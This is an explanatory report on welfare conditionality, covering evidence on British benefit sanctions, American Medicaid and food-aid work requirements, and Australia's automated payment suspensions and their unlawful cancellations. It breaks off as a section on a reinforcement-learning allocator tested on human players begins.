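Interviews like these are good evidence of how a sanction leads to an eviction or a pointless job application. They cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers picked people from groups with unusually serious problems and lost touch with nearly half of them. They also cannot show the average effect of sanctions on employment, because that would require knowing how similar people fare without sanctions, and almost everyone in the study lived under some kind of conditionality. If 241 people's employment stayed the same, the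 conditions may have had no effect, or they may have kept some of them from moving further from work.

When the interviews took place, a sanction could last up to three years, but the longest fixed penalty is now about six months.

### Estimates from official records

Comparing sanctioned claimants with other claimants would be misleading, because the two groups already differed before any sanction. In Britain, claimants who were later sanctioned had earned an average of £162 a month in the six months before, while other claimants had earned £349. Researchers try to separate the effect of the sanction from these differences.

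*Punitive Sanctions and the Transition Rate From Welfare to Work* (van den Berg, van der Klaauw and van Ours, 2000) follows people in Rotterdam who had lost a job and started claiming welfare in 1994. It jointly models the chance of being sanctioned and the chance of finding work, allowing for unobserved traits that affect both. If people become more likely to find work just after a sanction, the timing helps to identify the sanction's effect.

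A Dutch study found that a sanction roughly doubled the rate at which people moved into work. If 35% of a group would otherwise find a job within a year, doubling the rate would raise that share to about 58%. The cuts were small, at most 20% of the benefit and usually for a month or two, because the Dutch state guaranteed a minimum income. However, the welfare office also advised sanctioned people and monitored them more closely, and the study cannot separate the effects of this from the effect of losing money.

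Arni, Lalive and van Ours (2009), in *How Effective are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions*, also looked at what happened after people left unemployment. Their sample covered nearly 24,000 periods of unemployment in Switzerland among people aged 30 to 55 who had recently been in work. A Swiss sanction stopped all unemployment benefit, typically for up to 60 working days. People who lost their benefits found jobs faster, but the jobs paid less and ended sooner. Some people also left the labour force. Over the two years after leaving unemployment, a sanctioned worker lost the equivalent of 30 days' full pay.

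The British government's own evaluation, DWP's *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023), is less favourable still. It used the records of about 600,000 Universal Credit claimants from 2016 to 2018, and a larger sample for earnings. After a sanction, people left Universal Credit at a rate 8% higher than they otherwise would have. But the rate of leaving with recorded earnings from an employer fell by 24%, and the rate of leaving without such earnings rose by 86%.

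| Outcome | Netherlands | Switzerland | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving benefits for work | About twice the rate | Faster | 24% lower rate |
| Leaving without work | Not measured | Faster | 86% higher rate |
| Later earnings | Not measured | Lower | £34 a month lower |
| Job stability | Not measured | Shorter jobs | Little change in months employed |

The British figures show that a sanction can shorten claims without getting more people into work. Suppose that 100 claimants would normally leave Universal Credit in some period, 71 of them with earnings and 29 without. Applying the changes in the table gives 54 with earnings and 54 without. Eight more people have left, but 17 fewer have left with earnings, a drop that a government would miss if it counted only the fall in claims.

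Some people respond to a sanction by finding a job. They may search harder or accept a worse offer because they need money quickly, which would explain both the faster exits and the lower pay in Switzerland. Others have little prospect of work and stop claiming because the smaller payment is no longer worth the appointments. The evaluation found both responses among British claimants with a health condition. Those who started on the full work-search rules moved into earnings 23% faster after a sanction, but claimants with a health condition left Universal Credit without earnings at more than twice the usual rate.

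People with no recorded earnings may still have income from self-employment, informal work or a partner's wages. But the interviews suggest that at least some people who disappear from the benefit records are in Harry's position.

### How far to trust the British figures

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) finished its draft evaluation of benefit sanctions in 2020 and initially refused to publish it. In its *Benefit sanctions evaluation context note, 6 April 2023* (2023), DWP explained that the results might mislead people because they left out the deterrent effect and could not fully allow for differences between claimants.

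Three researchers discussed the draft with MPs in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Tom Waters of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research organisation, gave the example of a parent with a sick child, who might miss a Jobcentre interview and also have less time to apply for jobs. The evaluation would attribute the effects of both the missed interview and the child's illness to the sanction. Waters thought this made the study of little use. Patrick Arni, who had advised the department on the evaluation and led the Swiss study, expected a better method to show faster exits and a smaller loss of earnings, but still trusted the general direction of the results. Serena Pattaro, who had reviewed the international research, pointed out other studies that also found lower pay and more people leaving the labour force.

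The fall in exits to work is the least certain British result, because most foreign studies find an increase. The department suggests that the results differ because those studies cover insured workers with better job histories, whereas Universal Credit is means-tested. That could explain the difference from Switzerland. The Dutch claimants were also on means-tested welfare, but they had all lost jobs, and their cuts were much smaller and came with extra help. Any of these differences could contribute to the different results, as could the weaker British method.

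The evidence linking sanctions to lower earnings is stronger. All four studies of earnings that the department cites from a review by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found lower earnings. There is far less evidence on health. Pattaro's team had ministerial approval in 2018 to use benefit records to study hospital admissions and deaths, including suicides, but the department reversed the approval in 2022 after changes in data law.

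### The warning and the cut

In Switzerland, a claimant suspected of breaking the rules first received a letter and had about two weeks to explain. Around 20% of the people in the study got such a warning, but only 8% lost money. Some of the others had a good excuse, and those who found a job in time also avoided the cut.

Arni and colleagues found that a warning alone made people find work faster. It also lowered their later earnings, but unlike a benefit cut, it did not lead to less stable jobs. Perhaps someone who still has an income can afford to turn down a job that is unlikely to last. Warnings therefore seem to achieve some of the aims of sanctions with less damage, although they would probably stop working if no cut ever followed.

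The possibility of a sanction can also change what people do before they receive any letter. This deterrent effect is the department's main defence of the system. Only a small share of claimants are under sanction at any time, but the threat applies to all of them. In a 2015 survey, 72% of Universal Credit claimants agreed that it made them more likely to look for work. The department also cites randomised trials of weekly and fortnightly signing-on, which it says got people into work. These trials tested how often claimants had to report to the Jobcentre, within a system that already had sanctions, so they do not show how much the sanctions added.

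Survey answers about looking for work also don't show whether people searched seriously or sent the useless applications that Dwyer's interviewees described. Arni and colleagues used differences between Swiss regions to estimate that the deterrent effect of stricter monitoring could cost every unemployed worker up to four days' pay, presumably because people took worse jobs to avoid sanctions. Actual sanctions cost 8% of people 30 days' pay each, which averages only about two and a half days across everyone.

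### What claimants owe, and what they are owed

Defenders of sanctions cite employment figures, but they also appeal to reciprocity, the idea that people who receive support from others owe something in return. In Dwyer's study, most claimants agreed with this in principle. One disabled woman said, "you don't get owt for nowt". Claimants had more reason than most people to object, though the study was not designed to measure public opinion.

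Sanctions may also help preserve the benefits themselves. Van den Berg and colleagues describe a common view in the Netherlands that voters would stop supporting social security unless the state acted firmly against abuse. As Waters told MPs, a government that requires people to look for work needs some way to enforce that requirement. Waters considers it a political judgement how much hardship to accept in return.

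Critics reply that reciprocity also places duties on the state. Many of Dwyer's interviewees accepted conditions but thought the help they received was too poor to justify them. They also objected to sanctions on people who were too ill to work or were already working part-time. A lone father argued that the state should never sanction a parent, because the punishment falls on the children. By contrast, the political scientist Lawrence Mead argues that many people on disability benefits are held back more by their attitudes than by their health.

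Reciprocity is a good reason to ask claimants for a reasonable effort, but it does not determine how large the penalty should be, and it does not justify penalising people who made the effort. One woman, for example, told the Jobcentre that she would miss an appointment because of her brother's funeral, was told not to worry, and lost her benefit anyway.

### Recent rules in Germany and Britain

In November 2019, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state could require unemployed people to cooperate but could not cut their basic allowance by 60% or more for ordinary breaches without better evidence that such cuts worked. It accepted cuts of 30% as long as officials could make exceptions for hardship and restore the money once the person cooperated. In 2023, Germany introduced cuts of 10%, 20% and 30% for successive breaches. A 2024 law let officials withhold the whole allowance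 for up to two months from people who persistently refused work, and in October 2025 the governing parties agreed on a plan to stop payments after three missed appointments.

Britain has no such limit, and the Labour government has kept the system it inherited. Webster reports that the government left sanctions out of its review of Universal Credit and decided to apply them to young people who turn down help under its new Youth Guarantee. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026) records that when a minister was asked in March 2026 about cutting less than the full allowance, the minister pointed to the lower rates that already apply to some claimants. The daily sanction amounts rose in April along with the benefit.

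That month England also replaced its local scheme for emergency help with housing costs. Under the new guidance, councils cannot give housing help if the need results from a sanction. This leaves the repayable hardship payment as the main protection for families. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the government assesses the effect on children before it sanctions a lone parent, the department cited only these payments, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It also said it had no readily available figure for how many lone parents it sanctions.

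## Work requirements in American Medicaid and food aid

British advisers have to judge whether a claimant is trying hard enough to find work, while American work requirements are based on hours, which are easier to count. To keep Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, many adults must now spend 80 hours a month on work or another approved activity. Someone still has to prove those hours, and in Nebraska, the first state to enforce the new national rule, most of the recorded coverage losses are due to missing proof.

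### The 80-hour rule

President Trump signed the rule into law in 2025 as part of a large budget bill. It applies mainly to adults covered by the expansion of Medicaid, which most states have adopted. The expansion covers nearly all adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level, or about $22,000 a year for a single person (Families USA, 2026). About 20 million people will have to comply, according to Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast.

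People can reach 80 hours by combining work, volunteering and approved work programmes, and studying at least half-time also counts. According to slides from Nebraska's health department (Nebraska DHHS, 2026), anyone with a job can instead meet the requirement by earning about $580 a month, the equivalent of 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. Someone paid $15 an hour earns that in 39 hours.

The law exempts parents of young children, carers, and people with disabilities or serious illnesses. GoodRx also lists pregnant women, disabled veterans, people in drug or alcohol treatment, and those already subject to work requirements in other programmes.

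The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, CMS (2025), says the reforms are meant to connect adults with work, reduce improper enrolment and keep the programme sustainable. Supporters also expect the reforms to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. These aims can conflict, because Medicaid spending falls whether people leave because they found a job with insurance or lose coverage because they lost a form.

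Nebraska's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, stresses the first aim. He told Tradeoffs that he wants to use the new information about members to refer them to job programmes. Nebraska started eight months before the deadline partly for this reason.

### Arkansas in 2018

Arkansas had already tried a similar rule. From June 2018, it required adults aged 30 to 49 to report 80 hours a month, at first only through a website. Anyone who fell short for three months in a calendar year lost coverage until the next year. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

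Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas*, measured the effects of the state's work requirement with telephone surveys of nearly 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states, in 2016 and again in late 2018. They compared the changes among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with changes among other age groups and in the other states.

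In the targeted age group, the share with Medicaid or marketplace insurance fell from 70.5% to 63.7%. The share with no insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, a significantly worse change than in the comparison groups. Employment fell from about 42% to 39%, but the researchers found no significant effect from the policy.

More than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the work requirement or should have been exempt. The threat of losing benefits could therefore have moved at most about 5% of them into work, an effect that a survey of this size could easily miss. But when a policy can change so few people's behaviour, threatening everyone has little benefit.

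The same figure suggests that many people who lost coverage were complying or exempt. If Arkansas had removed only those who were neither, coverage in the age group would have fallen by about 3.5 percentage points, roughly half the fall found in the survey. People may have exaggerated their hours to the interviewer, though they had no benefit to gain by it.

A third of the people subject to the rule had heard nothing about it, and 44% were unsure whether it applied to them. Like the Moroccan parents who did not know that their payments depended on attendance, people who did not know about the rule could not respond to it, but they could lose far more than most of those parents.

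A follow-up study, *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (Sommers, Chen and colleagues, 2020), found that most of the coverage losses reversed after the court order. It again found no increase in employment, this time over 18 months. Among people aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, half had serious problems paying off medical debt, and 64% had put off taking medicines because of the cost.

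### Food aid in Virginia

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps, has a much older work requirement. Adults without disabilities or dependent children can get only three months of food aid in three years unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. States can suspend this limit where jobs are scarce. Virginia did so after the 2008 financial crisis and brought the limit back in 2013.

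*Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2023) used Virginia's records of food aid and wages to compare people just under and just over 50, the age at which the work requirement then ended. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference at that age probably comes from the rule.

The work requirement made people already receiving food aid 23 percentage points, or 64%, more likely to leave the programme. This implies that about 36% would have left anyway and 59% left under the rule. Fewer people also joined or returned, so total participation among those subject to the requirement fell by 53%. The study found no effect on employment, and only some analyses hinted at higher earnings.

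This evidence is stronger than the Arkansas surveys because it relies on official records and a sharper comparison. It applies best to people around 50, who may find it harder to get a new job than a 25-year-old would. Wage records, here and in studies of British sanctions, also leave out most self-employment and cash work.

Virginia's work requirement was especially likely to take food aid away from homeless adults, who have few other options, even though screening is supposed to deter people with better ones. The 2025 budget law nevertheless ended an exemption for homeless people from the food-aid work requirement and raised the requirement's upper age limit to 64.

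### How Nebraska checks

Nebraska applied the new Medicaid rule to applicants from 1 May 2026. It checks existing members at renewal, starting with those whose coverage ended on 31 July. Members who were due to renew in May or June do not have to meet the requirement until 2027.

The state first tries to verify automatically that a person meets the condition, using records it already has or can obtain without asking the person for proof. These include its own case files, Medicaid claims and data held by credit rating agencies, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. In July, Gonshorowski said automatic verification settled about 74% of cases. *A Closer Look at Nebraska* (Diana and Mudumala, 2026) describes a January meeting at which officials acknowledged that the records work much better for some activities than for others.

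| Way to qualify | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Earning $580 in a month | Income data the state already holds |
| Serious illness | Medicaid claims for diagnoses, hospital stays and equipment such as wheelchairs |
| Studying | College enrolment data, which the state was still exploring in January |
| Volunteering | None identified by January |

If the records do not show that a person complies or is exempt, the state asks the person for proof. Under the federal rule, it must send a notice of noncompliance and allow 30 days for a reply, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the person still does not provide proof, the state refuses the application or ends coverage. Gonshorowski said that staff review each refusal several times before sending it, and people can appeal to a state hearing.

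Existing members have an easier test than applicants. As Nebraska Appleseed's *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements* explains, a member needs only one qualifying month since their last renewal, which in 2026 was usually a year earlier. An applicant in May had to have worked, studied or volunteered enough in April. This is hard on people who apply because they have just lost a job. A worker laid off in early March who applied in May would fail, while a member with the same work history would pass.

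Nebraska sent more than 75,000 letters about the new rule, along with 38,000 texts and 10,000 emails. Amy Behnke, who runs an association of Nebraska health centres, said some people filled in a declaration online, then got the same form in the post and did not know whether to fill it in again. When a Tradeoffs producer tested the state's helpline, she waited about half an hour and lost the connection once. The state had decided not to hire more staff for the new rules, but budgeted $8.2 million over two years for contractors to carry out these and other Medicaid changes.

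NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha with kidney cancer, diabetes and chronic lung disease. A hospital told him that he no longer had Medicaid and would have to pay for his appointments himself. When he called for help, he said, a representative told him that he had not met his work requirement. The requirement has a medical exemption meant for people with illnesses like his. He cancelled a scan and other tests, and an appointment with a visiting doctor was delayed by a month.

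The rule can also keep people from getting care while they still have insurance. One advocate told Tradeoffs about a blind woman who began cancelling her medical appointments because she assumed she would lose coverage. Her disability exempted her from the rule, and a count of people removed from coverage would not include her.

### The first figures

Nebraska published its first results in September. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 people who lost coverage or were denied it because of the requirement. Of the members who lost coverage at renewal, 92% had failed to provide information that the state requested, as had 84% of the applicants denied under the requirement.

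The true total could be much higher. Nebraska turned down another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason", a category it has not explained. Some may have earned too much or lived in another state, but others may have failed to complete the new paperwork. If paperwork was the reason for a quarter of them, the total would double.

The state's account is much more positive. In November, a health department spokesperson told NPR that the rollout had "been very successful". He pointed to figures in KFF's *Early Medicaid Work Requirement Insights From Nebraska* (2026), which show that 86% of the applicants subject to the rule either complied or were exempt, and 93% of existing members stayed insured. Later that month, Galewitz (2026) reported in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that the data had added to concerns about red tape.

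The retention rate was 93%, but most members never had to send anything. If automatic verification settled 74% of these cases too, the 7% who lost coverage came from the remaining 26%, so more than one in four people who had to supply proof lost their insurance. Arkansas did worse: Tradeoffs reports that it approved many people automatically, but most of those who had to file their own paperwork lost coverage.

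The losses so far come from only a few months of renewals. About 70,000 Nebraskans are subject to the rule, so a 7% loss over a full round of renewals would be about 4,900 people. From 2027 the state will check members every six months. At the same loss rate per check, about 13.5% of a group would lose coverage within a year, although some could return. Members will also have only six months to find a qualifying month, which may raise the loss rate. Manatt Health, a consultancy, estimates that as many as 30,000 Nebraskans could lose Medicaid by 2028.

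### What a missing form can tell us

A missing form does not prove that the person was working, though critics of the rule often treat every loss of benefits over paperwork as a mistake. Some people who never replied were probably working for cash or too ill to deal with the letter. Others may have moved away, found a job with insurance, or done none of the approved activities and seen no point in answering.

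Diana and Mudumala report that about 65% of the Nebraskans without dependent children who might be subject to the rule already worked 80 hours a month or studied. That figure can't be applied to the people who lost coverage, because the database check first removes those whose status is easiest to confirm. For example, if 85 of every 100 members comply or are exempt, and the databases confirm 74 of them, only 11 of the remaining 26 (42%) would qualify. Each of those 11 could wrongly lose coverage, and in the compliance rule, the chance of that happening to people who comply weakens the threat.

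Many people in Nebraska also lost Medicaid for procedural reasons before the work requirement. In September 2025, these cases made up 53% of removals at renewal. That figure covers a wider group of people than the 92%, so the difference between the two does not measure the effect of the new rule.

Gonshorowski plans to watch the number of appeals, which he calls "the ultimate bellwether" of whether the process works. In late July there had been none, because no one had yet lost coverage. But as with drivers in Chicago, some people who lose coverage by mistake will never appeal, perhaps because they don't understand what happened or are too ill to contest it.

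### When the state finds the proof

Automatic verification avoids many of these problems. Nebraska renewed 2,449 members because they had met the activity requirement, and 97% of them met the $580 income test. The Georgetown centre does not know whether the state found all of these earnings in its own data, but income is one of the easiest things for the state to check without sending a form.

The other 3%, about 70 people, qualified through a different activity. Perhaps few members volunteer or study enough, or perhaps more do but could not prove it. People with irregular income also have trouble proving that they qualify, because many states' older computer systems cannot easily track gig work. An Uber driver who works enough every month may still have to assemble the evidence by hand.

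Exemptions matter even more than wages, since about 61% of the members who kept their coverage were exempt, mainly as parents or because of poor health. Nebraska identifies people who are too ill to work by looking for a serious diagnosis together with signs of severity, such as a recent hospital stay. Gonshorowski criticises lists that exempt anyone with a diabetes code or a wrist splint, since many of those people can work. A stricter list exempts fewer people who can work, but it will also miss sick people who have not had a hospital stay.

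A federal rule issued in June would make health exemptions harder to automate. During 2027, people will be able to tell the state that they are too frail to work. From 2028, they will have to prove that their condition stops them from working, probably with a doctor's note. More than two dozen states have sued to block the change. If they lose, someone whose cancer already appears in the state's records may still need a doctor to confirm that it prevents them from working.

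States can also accept people's word on other parts of the requirement. *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) reports that 29 of 43 states planned to use self-declaration and 5 had ruled it out. The centre argues that the federal government is breaking the law by requiring states to verify these declarations. Self-declaration lets some people lie. It saves honest people from having to find payslips, but doesn't help those who never open the letter.

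### The option to delay

Iowa and Montana also planned to start early, according to KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*. Most of the other states covered by the rule were due to start on 1 January 2027. In June, CMS estimated that 2.3 million people would lose Medicaid in 2027, rising to more than 3 million in 2028. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected losses of 4.9 to 10.1 million in 2028. To help states prepare, CMS (2026) announced $200 million in grants and more than $600 million in support from technology companies.

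On 13 November, the federal government gave states the option to wait until July 2027 before refusing or removing otherwise eligible people who fail to meet the work requirement, which still begins in January. Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, reports that states are meant to use the time to test and improve their systems. Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026) quotes a federal official, Dan Brillman, as saying that people whose compliance or exemption appears in state data "should not have to track down paperwork to prove it".

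States have until 11 December to decide whether to delay enforcing the Medicaid work rules. By 20 November, four states, including Connecticut and California, planned to do so (Casolo, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, 2026). At the end of November, PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026) reported that recipients still did not know when the rules would affect them. Democrats, who won majorities in Congress in November, have promised to vote in January to repeal the rules, but Trump could veto the repeal.

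KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains that states that delay enforcement will still have to check who meets the requirement. They will therefore have a list of people who would have lost their insurance but still have it. Before anyone loses insurance and misses medical care, a state could call some of these people to learn how many were working, how many were too ill to work, and how many never saw the letter about the requirement.

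## Automated payment suspensions in Australia

Australia uses software to suspend unemployment payments when a record shows that someone has missed a required task. The person then has to get the payments restarted. These rules, called the Targeted Compliance Framework, have been in force since July 2018. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, reported in *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that 734,220 people had a total of 1,373,295 suspensions in the year to June 2024.

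The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits. Most job seekers have a provider, an outside organisation that the department pays to help them find work. The provider sets their tasks, such as job applications and appointments, and records any they miss. In May 2025, 29% of job seekers had no provider and reported their tasks online.

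### From a missed appointment to a stopped payment

A suspension normally takes these steps.

| Step | What happens | Who can or must act |
|---|---|---|
| Missed task | The provider or the department's system records a failure | The provider can accept a valid reason |
| Automatic check | Services Australia's software compares the date with exemptions and income on file | Nobody |
| Notice | The job seeker has five business days before the payment stops | The job seeker must give a valid reason or re-engage |
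| Suspension | The payment stops | The provider sets a "reconnection requirement", which the job seeker must meet |
| Four weeks without reconnecting | The payment may end | The job seeker must contest the cancellation |

If nobody does anything after the first entry, the payment stops. A job seeker who reconnects in time gets the missed money in full.

The automatic check can catch a failure recorded on a day when the person was exempt, but it cannot determine whether the provider's entry was fair. A provider might book an appointment during someone's shift at work, or enter it in the diary only after the appointment time has passed. The department told the Ombudsman that it had a monitoring tool to flag both practices, but later in the investigation said the tool was unfinished.

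The provider's records also affect whether a payment restarts. In an example from Services Australia's staff instructions, someone misses an appointment on 4 May 2022 and the payment stops on 11 May. The person attends a regular appointment on 15 May, but the payment still ends on 2 June. When the person calls the next day, a staff member has to check the provider's online diary. Attending an appointment is apparently not enough to restart the payment unless the provider also records that the person has reconnected.

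### Demerits and the Penalty Zone

Everyone with mutual obligations starts in the Green Zone. Failing to meet an obligation without a valid reason earns a demerit and moves the person to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider interviews them to check whether they can do what their plan requires. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds them capable, they enter the Penalty Zone, where the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third ends the payment, and the person must apply again and wait four weeks. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* explains that it usually takes eight failures to reach cancellation for persistent failures.

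These interviews are the framework's main protection for people who cannot comply, but Services Australia's assessment comes late. It made 3,820 assessments between July and September 2024 and found in 51% of them that the person could not meet the requirements in their plan. Most of these people had presumably already collected five demerits for not meeting them. In 60% of these cases, the finding was due to information that the person had not disclosed before or the provider had not recorded.

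The Ombudsman found that payments in the Penalty Zone stopped as soon as the provider reported a failure, without the five days' notice. A Services Australia officer then spoke to the person and decided whether they had a reasonable excuse. From April 2022 to July 2024, officers investigated 18,170 of these failures and rejected about 4,900 (27%), but the people reported had already lost access to their money, at least briefly. The most common reasons for rejection were medical problems and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up at the wrong time or place. In some cases, the person had done everything required.

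### The case for automatic suspension

The government argues that a suspension gets people back in touch without permanently costing them money. DEWR describes the triggers as "designed to prompt re engagement". In the year to June 2024, 6,895 people permanently lost money through a financial penalty, about 1% of those suspended. In Britain, by contrast, a claimant can permanently lose money after missing a single appointment.

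Many job seekers respond quickly to a notice. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2023) reports 442,395 suspensions between April and June 2023, when job seekers had two days to respond before their payments stopped. ACOSS says there would have been about 56% more without those two days, which implies that roughly 36% of the cases heading for suspension ended within that time.

Most of the other suspensions also seem to have ended within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in one year under the rules that resumed in October 2026, mainly the four-week rule. That is about 6% of the suspensions in the year to June 2024, though the two periods may not match. Some of the people who lost payments had probably found work and had no reason to reconnect.

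The length of the delay within those four weeks matters a great deal. In 2025, the main unemployment payment was usually between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, below the poverty line of A$978 that the Ombudsman cites for a single adult. Someone on that income may miss a rent payment even if the money arrives in full ten days late.

A quick restart also doesn't show that the suspension was justified, because a person who forgot an appointment and a person whose provider entered the wrong date both have to phone and then get their money back. The restart figures show that stopping payments makes people get in touch, but they don't measure whether it gets them into work. The European evidence on whether sanctions do that is mixed.

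### A change in the law that never reached the software

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 covers penalties for persistent failures. Until 8 April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if a person in the Penalty Zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to decide whether the penalty was an appropriate response. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

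The software had been built for the old law and cancelled a payment once an officer recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the agencies left this process unchanged, and officers did not consider the new question of whether to cancel the payment. An officer who thought cancellation was too harsh had no separate step at which to decide against it.

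The Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. There were 985, affecting 964 people, from 8 April 2022 until the department paused them on 4 July 2024. This total covers every cancellation for persistent failures in that period, including those that a careful officer would have approved. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of job seekers with providers. The amendment also covered the one- and two-week penalties, which continued until March 2025 and are not included in these figures.

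The mistake began while officials were drafting the law. The department's policy staff intended the new wording to support existing practice. They assumed the department's lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the wording would do. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, the department repeated that no processes would change, and the Ombudsman found no record of further objections.

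Later checks missed the problem because they rested on the same assumption. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman saw no evidence that it tested those rules against the law. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions that the law did not support, but its staff believed the law supported these decisions.

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The department received draft advice in March 2024 but did not pause payment cancellations until July. It told the Ombudsman in November 2024. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that one more failure could end their payment. The department began contacting the people affected in June 2025.

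The software gave everyone in the same position the same unlawful result, whereas under a paper system some officers might have read the new law and started using their discretion. But because the error was uniform, the department could list every affected decision once it understood the mistake. Finding 985 bad decisions that individual officers had made for different reasons would have been much harder.

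An officer already spoke to each person before recording the failure that triggered the cancellation, but decided only whether the person had an excuse. The officers' involvement was more than symbolic, which is the standard that was at issue in the Amsterdam ruling on Uber, but the law required a decision on one more question.

### Faults in the software itself

The framework also had programming faults that made the software depart from the rules officials intended. The Ombudsman lists five, and the first two had similar effects.

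| Fault | Origin | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | July 2018, and policy changes in December 2020 | 1,165 |
| People stayed in the Penalty Zone after the removal of a demerit | The repairs to the first two errors | 73 |
| People entered the Penalty Zone before their assessment was complete | July 2018 | 88 |
| The four weeks for reconnecting started too early | December 2020 | Not yet settled |

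Testing the software against its own rules can find faults like these, but it could not have found the missing discretion, because in that respect the software worked as its designers intended.

The last fault affected a different type of cancellation, under section 42AM, which applies to people who do not reconnect within four weeks. The software counted the four weeks from the notice of the original failure instead of the later notice to reconnect, so people had two fewer days to reconnect. Services Australia's instructions seem to use the same wrong count, because the payment in their worked example ends only 22 days after the suspension. The department paused these cancellations in September 2024.

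The fault cancelled payments too early, and it most hurt people who would have reconnected in the remaining days and kept their payments. The department has not said how many such people there were. A Guardian analysis cited by the Commonwealth Ombudsman put the number of people whose payments were illegally cancelled at more than 300,000. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* says that anyone whose payment was cancelled under this rule from 7 December 2020 to the end of 2025 may be eligible for compensation.

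### Compensation

Of the 964 people, the department decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if officials had used their discretion properly. By 1 December 2025, it had judged that 651 of the 964 (68%) met this test and recommended compensation averaging about A$1,440, or roughly four weeks' benefit.

The true share may be higher. The department asked 361 people for more information because its records did not show that they had lost out. Only 54 replied, and 37 of those qualified. Some of the others may have had equally good claims but no longer had the evidence or never saw the letter.

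The Ombudsman called this approach unfair because it made people find old records to correct the government's mistake. People also had to claim separately for further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money while they had no income. Nobody had made such a claim by December 2025.

### Reviews and the partial restart

The department also commissioned Deloitte, a consulting firm, to compare the software with its policy and business rules. Deloitte finished in June 2025 and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. ACOSS (2025) quotes Deloitte's finding that the system applied penalties and suspensions automatically "without sufficient safeguards". But Deloitte saw no grounds to stop using penalties, and it reported a detected error rate of 0.01%. In *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence*, the Antipoverty Centre objects that this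 figure leaves out suspensions. The figure also counts only detected errors, so a similar count before September 2023 could have missed all of the unlawful cancellations for persistent failures.

The department accepted the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report. The second report recommended giving people in the Penalty Zone five days to respond before their payments stopped. Services Australia did not accept this, saying it was for the department to decide. DEWR now describes a five-day period for anyone who misses a task, with no exception for the Penalty Zone.

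In December 2025, the government announced A$44 million to repair the system, according to The Point (2026), a news site. Most of the money will pay for people to consider each job seeker's circumstances before a payment is reduced or cancelled. For this to work, the software must also let the reviewers decide against a penalty.

Ordinary suspensions for missed tasks continued throughout the pauses. On 26 October 2026, the department restarted cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. Before the restart, it cleared all recorded failures, lifted all active suspensions, corrected the date calculation, rewrote the notices and trained staff. Before providers suspend someone's payment for refusing work, they must now declare that they are satisfied the person refused it.

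Advocacy groups on the department's advisory panel opposed the restart. They said legal and human rights questions remained unanswered, and doubted that the agencies could handle the extra phone calls. A job seeker who tries to comply but cannot get through may miss the deadline and be wrongly cut off.

In August 2026, Simon Duggan, the department's secretary, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the remaining penalties would stay paused until the department had ensured human involvement and the proper use of discretion. He expected this to happen in the first quarter of 2027. The paused penalties include cancellations for persistent failures, which ended 985 payments in 27 months. The four-week rule, which accounted for most of the 80,000 cancellations in a single year, is already back in force.

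The 2022 law also required the department to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated decisions in employment services. The framework is still a draft more than four years later. DEWR consulted the public on it in September 2026 and is considering the responses.

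## A learned allocator tested on human players

Australian officials wrote the rules that their software enforced, but software can also learn a rule itself. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and several universities, tested one such rule on people in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. They trained a program to divide money among four players, who could keep their shares or return some of the money to a common pool. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many decisions, gets a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards decisions that score well.

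### The game

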